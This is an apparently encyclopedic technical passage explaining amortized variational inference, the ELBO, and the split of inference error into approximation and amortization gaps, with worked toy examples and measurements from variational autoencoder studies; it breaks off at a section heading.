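# Amortized inference and the amortization gap in learned neural world models

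## What amortized inference is and what it saves

Amortized inference uses one trained neural network to infer the hidden causes of many observations. For instance, the network might estimate a robot's position from each new set of sensor readings. A conventional algorithm starts afresh for every observation, whereas an amortized method does most of the computation once, during training, and then handles each observation in a single quick pass through the network. The name comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large purchase by spreading its cost over the years of use. The review *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) defines the term more broadly, as the use of past inferences to support future ones. The network's answer for a particular observation can be worse than one computed for that observation alone, and this shortfall is called the amortization gap.

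### Hidden causes and the posterior

When a lamp lights a sheet of paper, the eye receives only the product of the lamp's brightness and the fraction of light the paper reflects, so white paper under a dim lamp can look exactly like grey paper under a bright one. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used a continuous version of this problem as a test case. A version with two papers and two lamp settings is small enough to solve by hand.

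Suppose white paper reflects 80% of the light and grey paper 40%, and the lamp gives 100 units when bright and 50 when dim. Nine sheets in ten are white, and the lamp is bright four-fifths of the time, whatever the paper. These assumptions make up a generative model: a probability model p(x, z) of the observation x (the light at the eye) and the hidden causes z (the paper and the lamp). Now the eye receives 40 units. White paper under a dim lamp gives 40 units, and this combination had a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 beforehand. Grey paper under a bright lamp also gives 40, and had a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The other two combinations give 80 and 20 units, so the observation rules them out. Bayes' rule divides each surviving probability by their total:

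p(z|x) = p(x, z) / p(x), with p(x) = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

The result is a 69% probability of white paper and a dim lamp, and a 31% probability of grey paper and a bright one. This distribution over hidden causes given the observation is called the posterior.

The denominator, p(x), is the hard part to compute because it is a sum over every combination of causes that could have produced the observation. There were four combinations in this example, but thirty yes-or-no causes have more than a billion, and each further cause doubles the number. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) note in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that enumeration works well enough for a single cause with a modest number of values. With continuous causes the sum becomes an integral, which generally has no exact solution once a neural network links causes to observations, even in fairly simple models.

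### Approximating the posterior

Variational inference approximates the true posterior p with a simpler distribution q. One picks a variational family, a set of manageable distributions such as Gaussians, then searches it for the member q closest to p. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q || p), which is the average of log q(z) − log p(z) over values of z drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes its value.

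The example of the paper and the lamp shows how much this last property matters. Suppose the variational family contains only distributions in which paper and lamp are independent. Any member that leaves both uncertain gives some probability to white paper under a bright lamp, which the observation has ruled out, so KL(q || p) is infinite. The best member therefore puts all its probability on white paper and a dim lamp. Its divergence from the true posterior is 0.368 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Minimizing KL(p || q) instead selects the distribution that gives 69% to white paper and, independently, 69% to a dim lamp. This q has suitable uncertainty about each cause alone, but it puts 43% of its probability on combinations that cannot have happened.

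There is an obvious difficulty with searching for the q closest to a posterior that nobody can compute. The way around it is a score called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = average over q of [log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)]

This needs only the joint probability p(x, z), which the generative model supplies directly. Its connection to the posterior is an exact identity:

log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x))

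Bayes' rule gives log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z|x) for every z with nonzero posterior probability. Averaging both sides over q, then adding and subtracting log q(z|x), gives log p(x) as the sum of the ELBO and the divergence of q from the true posterior. We can compute the ELBO but not the divergence. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, however, any change to q that raises the ELBO must lower the divergence by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), which is why it is called a lower bound. In the example, log p(x) is log 0.26, or −1.347, and the overconfident q has an ELBO of log 0.18, or −1.715. The difference is the same 0.368 nats as before.

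This difference is the inference gap. In the example, the whole gap arises because no distribution in the variational family can express "either this pair or that pair". A network that picks a distribution from the family in one pass can add further error.

### One case at a time, or all cases at once

Per-case inference treats each observation as a separate problem. The variational form, as Kim and colleagues describe it, starts from arbitrary values for the parameters λ of q (for a Gaussian, its mean and variance), computes how the ELBO would change with λ, adjusts λ slightly to increase the ELBO, and repeats. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the generative model. When further steps no longer improve the ELBO, λ describes the approximate posterior for this observation, and the next observation starts again from arbitrary values. Sampling methods also start over for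 each case. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long chain of candidate causes whose frequencies approach the posterior. It remains the gold standard for accuracy, but Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* that it has to be rerun from scratch for each new dataset.

Amortized inference replaces the search by a function. An inference network, also called an encoder or recognition network, takes the observation x and outputs λ directly. Training shows it a batch of observations, computes the ELBO that its outputs achieve, and adjusts the network's weights φ to raise the total. The weights are the same for every observation. After training, a new observation needs one forward pass and no search at all. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes the change as turning an optimization problem into a regression problem, in which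 the network learns to predict the answer that optimization would have found. Side by side, the two objectives are:

- Per-case: the sum over observations of the highest ELBO that any λ achieves for that observation
- Amortized: the highest sum of ELBOs that any single φ achieves over all the observations together

The network can never do better than the per-case search, because the search could also have chosen any λ the network outputs. The network does worse whenever changing its weights to improve the result for one observation would worsen the result for another.

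Many applications instead train the network on simulations. They draw causes from the generative model, simulate an observation from them, and train the network to give high probability to the causes that were drawn. This method corresponds to minimizing KL(p || q) and requires only the ability to simulate, not to compute p(x, z). Li and colleagues observe that networks trained this way tend to cover all the plausible causes, and if training stops too early, their distributions tend to be too wide. The ELBO pushes the network the other way, towards a single explanation, as in the example of the paper and the lamp.

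### When training pays for itself

Let training cost C, one per-case inference c1 and one forward pass c2. Answering N questions costs N × c1 case by case and C + N × c2 with a network. The two are equal at

N = C / (c1 − c2)

Suppose training the network takes C = 1,000,000,000 units of computation, a single search takes c1 = 10,000, and a forward pass takes c2 = 1. The network then breaks even with per-case inference at about 100,000 questions. Below that number it uses more computation than per-case inference, and at a million questions it uses roughly a tenth as much. Reducing c2 further would hardly change the break-even point, which is approximately C/c1 because c2 is already negligible next to c1.

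Measured timings can give a much lower break-even point. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) compares amortized inference with MCMC on a small problem, inferring from a graph how likely nodes of two types are to be linked. Training on 480,000 simulated graphs took 38.85 minutes. The network then drew 500 posterior samples for each of 500 test graphs in a total of 0.92 seconds. MCMC needed 33.43 minutes for the same 500 graphs, or about four seconds each. With these figures, the formula gives a break-even point of about 580 graphs, so amortized inference took longer in total than MCMC on the 500 test graphs. The network's posteriors were close to those from MCMC, but when the test quantity was the log-likelihood of the data, only MCMC was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched the observed frequencies.

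Other comparisons put the break-even point lower still. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) cites a case in which a network overtook approximate Bayesian computation after five datasets or fewer. Approximate Bayesian computation is slow because it repeatedly simulates data and keeps the parameter values whose output resembles the observation. Between different neural methods, the break-even point could be dozens of datasets. C also depends partly on how many simulations one chooses to train on. In a harder version of the graph problem, training one architecture took 13.78 minutes on 3,200 simulated graphs and 294.58 minutes on 32,000, but the larger set only marginally improved that architecture's recovery of the true parameters.

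The formula applies only when one network can answer all N questions, which is often not the case. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) discusses the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick two-way choices as the build-up of noisy evidence. Experiments differ in the number and arrangement of their conditions, and a network trained for one design does not work for another. Training a new network for each design repeats the training computation that amortization was meant to spread across datasets. The relevant N is then the number of datasets per design, which may be small.

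The formula also ignores when the computation has to happen. A robot that must react within milliseconds has no time for a four-second search, and may need an inference network even if it never reaches the break-even point. Finally, the calculation treats the two methods' answers as equally good. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between MCMC, which is reliably accurate but needs a lot of computation, and amortized inference, which is nearly instant but has limited reliability for any given dataset. If a user has to check or repair the fast answers, c2 should include that work.

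### Where the idea came from

Amortized inference was in use before it had that name. In *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (1995), Hinton, Dayan and colleagues described a network with two sets of connections. The "generative" connections run from hidden causes down to the input, and the "recognition" connections run from the input up to the causes and act as an inference network. They called such a network a Helmholtz machine, after Hermann von Helmholtz, who had proposed that perception uses generative models. They wrote that computing the posterior exactly was "exponentially expensive", and their algorithm avoids it by alternating two phases. In the wake phase, the recognition connections infer hidden causes from real data, and the generative connections learn to reconstruct the data from those causes. In the sleep phase, the generative connections run on their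 own and produce "fantasies". The causes of each fantasy are known because the network used them to generate it, and the recognition connections learn to recover them.

Hinton and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses. First, their recognition connections treated the hidden units within a layer as independent. This cuts the description of n binary units from 2^n − 1 numbers to n, but it cannot express an either-or posterior like that of the paper and the lamp. They argued that the method could still work because the wake phase favours generative models whose true posterior is nearly independent. On a toy problem with small images of bars, the remaining divergence was only 0.08 bits. Second, the recognition connections learn from fantasies, which look unlike the real data early in training, so the query distribution in training (how often each kind of inference question occurs) differs from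 the one in use.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues used the term "amortized inference" in 2013 for a similar approach, in which computation done in advance makes later inference faster. They wanted to explain how people recognize objects and scenes in a few hundred milliseconds when Bayesian inference is slow. Their method learns "stochastic inverses" from samples. These are conditional distributions that lead step by step from observations back to causes. They used the inverses to generate proposals for an MCMC sampler, which could reject bad ones. On a network of 120 variables, they trained the inverses on ten inference problems and tested them on another. Large proposals did worse than an ordinary sampler when training data was scarce, but sped up convergence once there was enough.

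Two groups working at the same time developed the variational autoencoder, the form in general use today: Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Both trained the generative model and the inference network together on one objective, the ELBO, whereas wake-sleep had used a different objective in each phase. The ELBO averages over random draws from q, and it is not obvious how to pass a gradient back through a random draw. Both groups therefore wrote the draw as z = μ + σε, where the network outputs μ and σ, and all the randomness comes from a separate noise variable ε. The gradient then reaches the network's weights through μ and σ.

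Rezende and colleagues connected their recognition model with the term "amortised inference", citing a paper by Gershman and Goodman on human reasoning. They thought that besides reducing the computation needed for each inference, a shared network generalizes from one observation to the next, which also speeds up training. But they had to add noise to the network's inputs and samples during training, because without such regularization the recognition model gave inaccurate inferences for data it had not seen.

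### What counts as a world model

A variational autoencoder for photographs treats each picture separately. A world model here means a learned model of how hidden states change and how they produce observations. Some world models have an explicit rule for each process. In the hidden Markov model, which Kim and colleagues use as an example, each hidden state depends only on the one before it and produces one word of a sentence. The posterior is then a distribution over the hidden states behind everything observed so far.

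At the other end are predictors with no hidden variables in their equations. A recurrent language model assigns a probability to each next word given the previous ones, and that is all it does. Its model of the world, if it has one, is implicit in its weights. Inference still comes in, because if some hidden cause z did shape the text, the correct prediction is an average over the posterior:

p(next word | words so far) = sum over z of p(next word | z, words so far) × p(z | words so far)

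A predictor that correctly computes the left side matches the result of posterior inference in one forward pass, without anyone specifying the causes.

A model designed to be explicit can end up implicit. Kim and colleagues describe posterior collapse, in which a text model with an explicit hidden variable learns to ignore it and becomes an ordinary language model. The distinction affects what a researcher can measure. With an explicit model, the researcher can compute the ELBO, run a per-case search on the same observation and see how much the network's answer falls short. An implicit predictor has no q to improve and no ELBO to compare, so the researcher has to know the right posterior from another source, usually by having generated the data.

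## How the inference error is split and measured in variational autoencoders

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, made this comparison for models of small images. Much research at the time focused on variational families richer than the Gaussian. A richer family should help if no Gaussian resembles the true posterior, but there is less reason to expect it to help if a good Gaussian exists and the inference network fails to output it. Cremer et al. split the inference gap into two parts to find out which was the case.

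### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

Let L[q] be the ELBO of the network's output q, and let q* be the member of the variational family with the highest ELBO for the observation in question. Adding and subtracting L[q*] gives

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The left side is the inference gap. The first bracket is the approximation gap, the error that remains with the best member of the family, q*. The second is the amortization gap, the extra error from using the network's output instead of that member. Neither gap can be negative, because no ELBO exceeds log p(x) and no member of the family has a higher ELBO than q*.

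Since log p(x) minus an ELBO equals a KL divergence, the same quantities can be written as

- Inference gap: KL(q || p(z|x))
- Approximation gap: KL(q* || p(z|x))
- Amortization gap: KL(q || p(z|x)) − KL(q* || p(z|x))

The amortization gap is the difference between the divergences of q and q* from the true posterior, not the divergence of q from q*. In the paper and lamp example, if a network's q puts all its probability on grey paper and a bright lamp, its ELBO is log 0.08, or −2.526. The best independent distribution, q*, puts all its probability on white paper and a dim lamp, and its ELBO is −1.715. The amortization gap is the difference, 0.811 nats. Adding the 0.368 nats that remain even with q* gives an inference gap of 1.179 nats. The divergence of q from q* is infinite, because they put all their probability on different pairs.

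A network can fail to output q* because no setting of its weights would produce the right output for every image, or because training stopped before it found the best weights. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates these two errors. It uses "amortization gap" for the error that would remain with the best possible weights and "optimization gap" for the rest. The amortization gap of Cremer and colleagues includes both, because they compare q* with the trained network's output.

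### Measuring them

The subtraction requires three numbers for each image. L[q] is the easiest to compute, by running the encoder and averaging over samples of z from its output (5,000 in the paper).

The second number, log p(x), has no exact formula, so they estimated it in two ways. One is importance weighting, which draws samples from q, averages the ratio p(x, z) / q(z|x), and takes the logarithm. The estimate approaches log p(x) as the number of samples grows, provided q gives some probability to every z that the posterior does. In the paper and lamp example, if q puts all its probability on white paper and a dim lamp, every sample gives a ratio of 0.18, so the average stays at 0.18 instead of reaching the true value of 0.26. Because the ratios are identical, their spread doesn't reveal the error.

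Annealed importance sampling avoids this dependence on the encoder by starting from the prior, the distribution of z before any observation. It then moves through a long series of distributions proportional to

p(z) × p(x|z)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1

This is the prior at β = 0 and the posterior at β = 1. At each step the algorithm multiplies a running weight by the ratio of the new density to the old one at the current z, then moves z with an MCMC step suited to the new distribution. Neighbouring distributions are almost identical, which keeps each ratio stable. The final weight equals p(x) on average. Cremer and colleagues ran 100 such chains per image through 10,000 intermediate distributions. Both methods tend to underestimate, so the team kept the higher estimate.

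The choice of method can matter a great deal. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, applied both to a variational autoencoder for handwritten digits with 50 hidden variables. Importance weighting put the average log-likelihood of test images at 826 nats, and annealed importance sampling at 991. (These values are positive because the model assigns densities to continuous pixel values.)

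An estimate that errs low needs to be checked against one that errs high. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, obtained a high estimate by running annealed importance sampling backwards from an exact posterior sample. No such sample is available for a real photograph, but if a researcher draws z from the prior and generates an image from it, that z is an exact posterior sample for that image. On simulated images, the forward and backward estimates can therefore bracket the true value. Cremer and colleagues found that the two estimates were within 0.1 nat of each other for their simpler datasets and within 1 nat for the hardest. The check applies to real images only to the extent that they resemble the simulated ones.

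The third number, L[q*], came from a separate search for each image that ignored the encoder and started from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the prior. The search compared average ELBOs every 100 steps and stopped after ten comparisons in a row without improvement. Because the search is local, it may settle on a distribution that is not the best in the family. L[q*] would then be too low, which would make the measured amortization gap too small and the approximation gap too large by the same amount. An error in log p(x) affects only the approximation gap. So if the published amortization gaps are wrong, they are more likely to be too small than too large.

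### The gaps in three image models

MNIST consists of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST of items of clothing, both reduced here to 28 × 28 black or white pixels. For 3-bit CIFAR, Cremer and colleagues took small colour photographs and set each colour channel of each pixel to on or off. The encoders for digits and clothing had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the one for photographs had three convolutional layers. Because a separate search for every image is slow, they measured the gaps on samples of the training images. With a Gaussian family, in which the hidden variables are independent, the average gaps in nats were:

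| Dataset | Images measured | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 100 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The amortization gap makes up 48% of the total error for digits, 58% for clothing and 72% for photographs. Most of the error on the two harder datasets therefore came from the network rather than the Gaussian family. However, three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the photograph figure is based on only 100 images.

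These numbers can be read as storage sizes in compression. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, note that a lossless compressor built on a variational autoencoder needs roughly −ELBO, converted to bits, to store an image. For the photographs, using the network's q instead of q* would add about 54 bits per image, compared with the roughly 1,180 bits that log p(x) corresponds to.

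The size of the gap in nats does not determine how much it harms a decision. The overconfident q for the paper and the lamp is 0.368 nats from the posterior. Trusting q does no harm if the task is only to name the more likely colour. But someone who trusts it enough to take a bet that wins 1 if the paper is white and loses 3 if it is grey will lose 0.23 per bet on average, because the true probability of white is only 69%.

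Cremer and colleagues next widened the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units. The amortization gap fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST, as one would expect if the smaller encoder had too little capacity. However, the comparison is not quite clean, because they trained a new generative model with each encoder, which changed the posteriors. On Fashion-MNIST the approximation gap rose from 3.06 to 3.65, although the family was still Gaussian, so the total inference gap fell by only 0.54 nats.

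### Why a richer family also helped the network

To keep the posteriors fixed, they ran another experiment on MNIST. They trained a variational autoencoder, discarded its encoder and froze its decoder, the network that turns hidden causes into an image. Then they trained new encoders for the frozen decoder. The new encoders had no hidden layers, so their raw outputs were linear functions of the pixels. The researchers chose such weak encoders to produce a large amortization gap.

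With a Gaussian family, the approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap was 43.22. With a normalizing flow, they were 0.43 and 12.86. A normalizing flow passes a Gaussian sample through a series of invertible transformations, which can produce a more complicated distribution. The flow reduced the approximation gap by about 1.5 nats, as intended, but the amortization gap fell by about 30.

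The reason lies in how the flow transforms a sample. It splits z into two halves and changes one half according to the other:

new z1 = z1 × σ(z2) + μ(z2)

A similar step then changes z2 according to the new z1. Both σ and μ are neural networks with hidden layers. If the right value of z1 for an image is a nonlinear function of its pixels, a linear encoder with a Gaussian family cannot output it. With a flow, the encoder can set z2 to a linear function of the pixels, and μ can then turn this into the nonlinear function required for z1. The flow's weights add hidden layers to the encoder and also let the variational family represent more shapes. Cremer and colleagues concluded that earlier papers may have credited richer families with improvements that came from smaller amortization errors.

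A richer family does not always shrink the amortization gap. When the encoder had its usual hidden layers and was trained together with the decoder, a flexible flow-based family had a slightly larger amortization gap than the Gaussian on all three datasets (for example, 42.12 against 37.47 nats on 3-bit CIFAR). The large benefit appeared when the encoder was very weak and the decoder was fixed.

### How the decoder adapts to the approximation

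In the complete models, the decoder changes in a way that makes inference easier. On MNIST, the best set of independent Gaussians came within 1.43 nats of the posterior, although one would expect the posterior for a picture to be more complicated than that. To test whether this was a property of digits or of the training, Cremer and colleagues took a second MNIST model, trained with the flexible family, and searched for the best Gaussian for each of its posteriors. The best Gaussian was 24.6 nats away, whereas the best flexible distribution was 1.44 nats away. On Fashion-MNIST, the best Gaussian was 3.06 nats away in the model trained with Gaussians and 35.05 nats away in the model trained with the flexible family. The images were the same within each comparison, so the difference must come from what the decoders had learned.

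Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, explain the pressure behind this by rewriting the training objective. Maximizing the average ELBO is equivalent to minimizing

KL(true data distribution || model's data distribution) + average of KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x))

The decoder's weights affect both terms, so training can improve the score either by making the model describe the data better or by making the model's posteriors easier for q to match. If a simpler posterior improves the second term more than it worsens the first, the model ends up describing the data less well.

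*The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) gives a toy example in which the encoder's limits keep the decoder from learning the true rule. The hidden cause z comes from a standard Gaussian, and the observation x is z² plus a little noise. A large x could have come from a positive or a negative z, so the posterior over z has two peaks, at √x and −√x. The decoder is a polynomial with terms up to z³, so it could represent z² exactly. But when trained with a Gaussian encoder, it becomes a mostly linear function of z, because a linear decoder has a Gaussian posterior, which the encoder can match. The resulting world model gets both the relationship between causes and observations and the distribution of x wrong.

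In *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020), Yacoby and colleagues ruled out a stuck optimizer as the explanation on synthetic datasets by starting half of their training runs at the true generative model. On some datasets, such as noisy points scattered around a strongly curved surface, a different model still ended with the highest ELBO. According to the paper, even among models that fit the data well, the objective selects one with simple posteriors, and its hidden variables may carry little information about the observation.

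The gaps do not reflect this damage, because they compare q with the learned model's posterior, not with the process that produced the data. In the toy example, a perfectly linear decoder would have an approximation gap of zero. When Cremer and colleagues gave the MNIST decoder four hidden layers instead of none, the approximation gap fell from 3.90 to 1.63 nats. That model also described the digits much better, but the smaller gap alone could not have shown this improvement.

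The training schedule also affects how strongly the decoder adapts. The models above started training with almost no weight on the term −log q(z|x) in the ELBO, and the weight rose gradually to its full value. Without this warm-up, even a model trained with the flexible family ended up with nearly Gaussian posteriors. On MNIST, the best flexible distribution then beat the best Gaussian by only 1.8 nats, compared with 23.2 nats with the warm-up. On Fashion-MNIST, log p(x) was also about 5 nats lower without the warm-up. The decoder may settle on simple posteriors before it learns to use the flexible family.

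### Encoders overfit more than decoders

All the gaps in the table come from training images. To see how the gaps differ on new images, Cremer and colleagues tracked them on 100 training and 100 validation images while training on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, but the amortization gap was larger on the validation images. In every model they tried, the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. Giving the encoder more capacity therefore has a drawback. A model with a larger encoder and one with a flow reached similar values of log p(x) on validation images, but the ELBO was significantly lower with the larger encoder because its inference did not generalize well beyond the training images.

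Wu and colleagues had seen signs of the same thing. When they trained their 50-variable model, the importance-weighted estimate, which depends on the encoder, began to fall after 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The estimate from annealed importance sampling, which doesn't depend on the encoder, held steady.

Zhang and colleagues later tested this more directly. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST for 1,000 epochs, during which its ELBO on test images first improved and then deteriorated. At several points they froze the decoder and refitted the encoder to the test images. This almost eliminated the deterioration, so the decoder had overfitted only slightly. Refitting on test data can diagnose the problem but not fix it, since new images are not available beforehand in practice. For practical use, they proposed training the encoder partly on images generated by the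 decoder, much as the sleep phase of wake-sleep does. The decoder can generate unlimited images, but they help only as far as they resemble real ones. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reports that samples from a pre-trained diffusion model, another kind of image generator, also improve inference on new data.

A model can have a small inference gap on its training data and still be bad. When Cremer and colleagues trained on only 1,000 digits, the gap on those digits nearly vanished, but performance on test images got worse.

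### Later measurements

The models of 2018 were tiny by present standards, and few studies have repeated the full measurement on larger ones. Recent work that measures the gap against a known posterior still tends to use small problems. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) used a problem with two hidden variables and three observed ones, and fixed the decoder to the true generative process. A plain encoder with only two hidden units reached an ELBO of −7.83. Adding a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input raised this to −6.36. Much of the gain came from size alone, since a plain encoder with about as many parameters as the two networks together reached −6.84. On MNIST, their method raised the test ELBO from −79.42 to −78.68. But they did not search for q* there, and they trained the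 decoder too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a smaller amortization gap.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses networks that infer a whole function from n example points. In a simple case where the network averages its encodings of the points, the error in its variances adds an amortization gap that shrinks roughly as 1/n. If the network averages products of encoded features instead, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n². The information an encoder discards when it summarizes the data can therefore matter as much as its number of weights.

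*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that the gap cannot be zero for one widely used encoder. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break down a language model's internal activity into interpretable features, assuming that only a few of many possible features are active at once. The encoder multiplies the activity by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. If the activity has M dimensions, the results of the multiplication also span at most M dimensions, which is too few to recover every sparse combination of a larger number of features. A slower method that searches for the sparse combination separately in each case can recover it under standard conditions. Inference here seeks a single best set of feature strengths rather than a posterior distribution, so the gap is not measured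 in nats. On activity from the 2019 language model GPT-2, encoders with hidden layers found more interpretable features than the standard kind.

The closest thing to a measurement across model sizes comes from image compression. A learned image codec uses an encoder to turn a picture into hidden values, stores them, and reconstructs the picture with a decoder. Optimizing the hidden values separately for each picture shows how much compression is lost when the encoder computes them in one pass. For one recent codec, *MLICv2* (2025) reports that leaving out this refinement increases the number of bits by about 4.89%. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Gap Between Principle and Practice of Lossy Image Coding*, ran 5,000 optimization steps on each of 24 photographs, using codecs of increasing size. Optimization improved compression for every codec, but by less as the codecs grew. Since they enlarged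 the encoder and decoder together, the trend could reflect better encoders, decoders whose best hidden values are easier to predict, or both.

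## Why the errors are systematic

The gaps measured so far are averages over many images, so they do not show which images have the large errors. We can see where large errors occur by solving a small example exactly. An inference network must give the same output for all observations it cannot distinguish, so its errors occur in particular cases and in a particular direction, and both are often predictable.

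### A network that registers only the sign

Suppose a hidden cause z has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation x is z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. The variational family is the set of all Gaussians, which includes every such posterior, so the approximation gap is zero. But the inference network's output depends only on the sign of x, so it gives one Gaussian for every positive x and another for every negative x. All of its error is therefore amortization gap.

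If the output has mean m and variance s², its divergence from the true posterior is

KL(q || p) = (m − x/2)² + s² − 1/2 − ½ log(2s²)

ELBO training minimizes the average of this gap over x. For positive observations, the best m is the average of x/2, which is 0.564, and for negative ones it is −0.564. The best s² is 1/2 in both cases. The gap for a single observation is then (0.564 − |x|/2)², which averages 0.182 nats.

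The gap varies widely around that average. It is about 0.004 nats at x = 1 and 2.06 nats at x = 4, some 500 times as much. Observations further than 3 from zero make up 3.4% of the total but account for 27% of the error. The direction of the error is also predictable. The network's mean is too low for every x above 1.13, so averaging its answers over a thousand large observations would still give a result that is too low.

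### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The network trained on the ELBO is also overconfident. Its variance of 1/2 is correct when x is known, but too small when only the sign of x is known. The correct variance is then 0.682, which is the 1/2 that remains even when x is known plus 0.182 for the variation in x/2 among observations of the same sign. As a result, the network's 90% intervals contain the true z only 84% of the time.

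The errors are systematic because of the order of q and p in the divergence. Averaged over the positive observations, KL(q || p) equals, up to a constant, the divergence of q from the normalized geometric mean of their posteriors. A geometric mean is high only where all the distributions are reasonably high. For Gaussians of equal variance, it is another Gaussian of the same variance, however far apart their means are, so disagreement among the posteriors adds nothing to the uncertainty in q. With KL(p || q), the ordinary average of the posteriors replaces the geometric mean, and this average is as wide as the actual spread of z.

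Training on simulated pairs of a cause z and data x minimizes KL(p || q). In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) explain why this doesn't require computing a posterior. Drawing a cause and then data from it gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing the data first and then a cause from the exact posterior. This equivalence holds only if the data come from the model, whereas minimizing KL(q || p) allows training on observations from any source.

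For the sign-only network, the two kinds of training compare as follows:

| Training | Stated variance | Average KL(q, p) | Average KL(p, q) | 90% intervals that contain z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 84% |
| Simulated pairs | 0.682 | 0.208 | 0.155 | 90% |

The second network is better calibrated but scores worse on the ELBO, so a small amortization gap does not guarantee calibrated uncertainty. But the second network is calibrated only on average over all the cases it cannot distinguish. At x = 4, its 90% interval contains z 46% of the time, only slightly better than the 35% for the network trained on the ELBO.

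The direction of the KL divergence matters only when q cannot match the posterior in every case. Wide distributions also have drawbacks. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gives an example similar to that of the paper and the lamp, in which minimizing KL(p || q) centres a single Gaussian between two separate peaks, where there may be little probability.

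Mittal and colleagues tested a problem like this, in which a network infers the centres of two clusters from a set of points. Swapping the two clusters leaves the data equally probable, so the posterior has two peaks. With a Gaussian family, the prediction error was 2.50 after training with KL(p || q) and 0.49 with KL(q || p), while random guessing gave 5.00. With a normalizing flow, which can represent more than one peak, the errors were 0.62 and 0.47. Mittal and colleagues therefore favour KL(q || p) when the aim is prediction.

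Outside simulations, KL(p || q) is also harder to minimize, because it requires posterior samples for real observations. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (McNamara, Loper and Regier, 2024) criticizes a popular method, reweighted wake-sleep, which reweights samples from the inference network. The network then learns from its own outputs, and its distributions can become highly concentrated, even though people choose KL(p || q) to cover the whole posterior.

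### Limited capacity and the query distribution

The sign-only network has too little capacity, and adding a little more greatly reduces the average gap. Suppose the network can also detect whether |x| exceeds a threshold set by training. The best threshold is 1.39, which reduces the average gap from 0.182 to 0.059 nats but still leaves a gap of 0.87 at x = 4. A threshold of 3 would have reduced the gap at x = 4 to 0.06, but left the average at 0.132. Training uses the extra capacity to distinguish between ordinary observations because they are much more common.

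The training objective weights each observation's gap by how often the observation occurs. Values of |x| above 4 come up about once in 200 draws, so lowering the gap there by one nat improves the objective only if it raises the gap elsewhere by less than about 0.005 nats.

Changing the query distribution therefore changes where the errors occur, even if the generative model, and so the correct posterior for each x, stays the same. Suppose we train the sign-only network on observations with twice the usual spread, but still score it against the same posteriors. Its means become ±1.128. The gap at x = 4 falls from 2.06 to 0.76, while the gap at x = 1 rises from 0.004 to 0.39. The average gap on the original mix of observations rises to 0.50, nearly three times its previous value.

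### Failure to generalize

The sign-only network does about as well on new observations as on training observations, because each of its outputs summarizes half the training data. A large network could instead store the right answer for every training observation and be badly wrong on observations between them.

Zhang and colleagues call this loss the amortized inference generalization gap. They define it for a network that gives the best possible q on every training image, so all of its error appears on new images. A richer variational family improves the fit to the training images but does not make the network better at new ones.

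*A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* offers a possible explanation for why encoders overfit more than decoders. The encoder receives the same images in every pass through the data, while the decoder receives freshly drawn values of z, which seldom repeat. The paper also links overfitting to encoders whose output changes a lot when the image changes slightly. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image imperceptibly so that the model reconstructs something quite different.

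### Restricting the encoder or enlarging it

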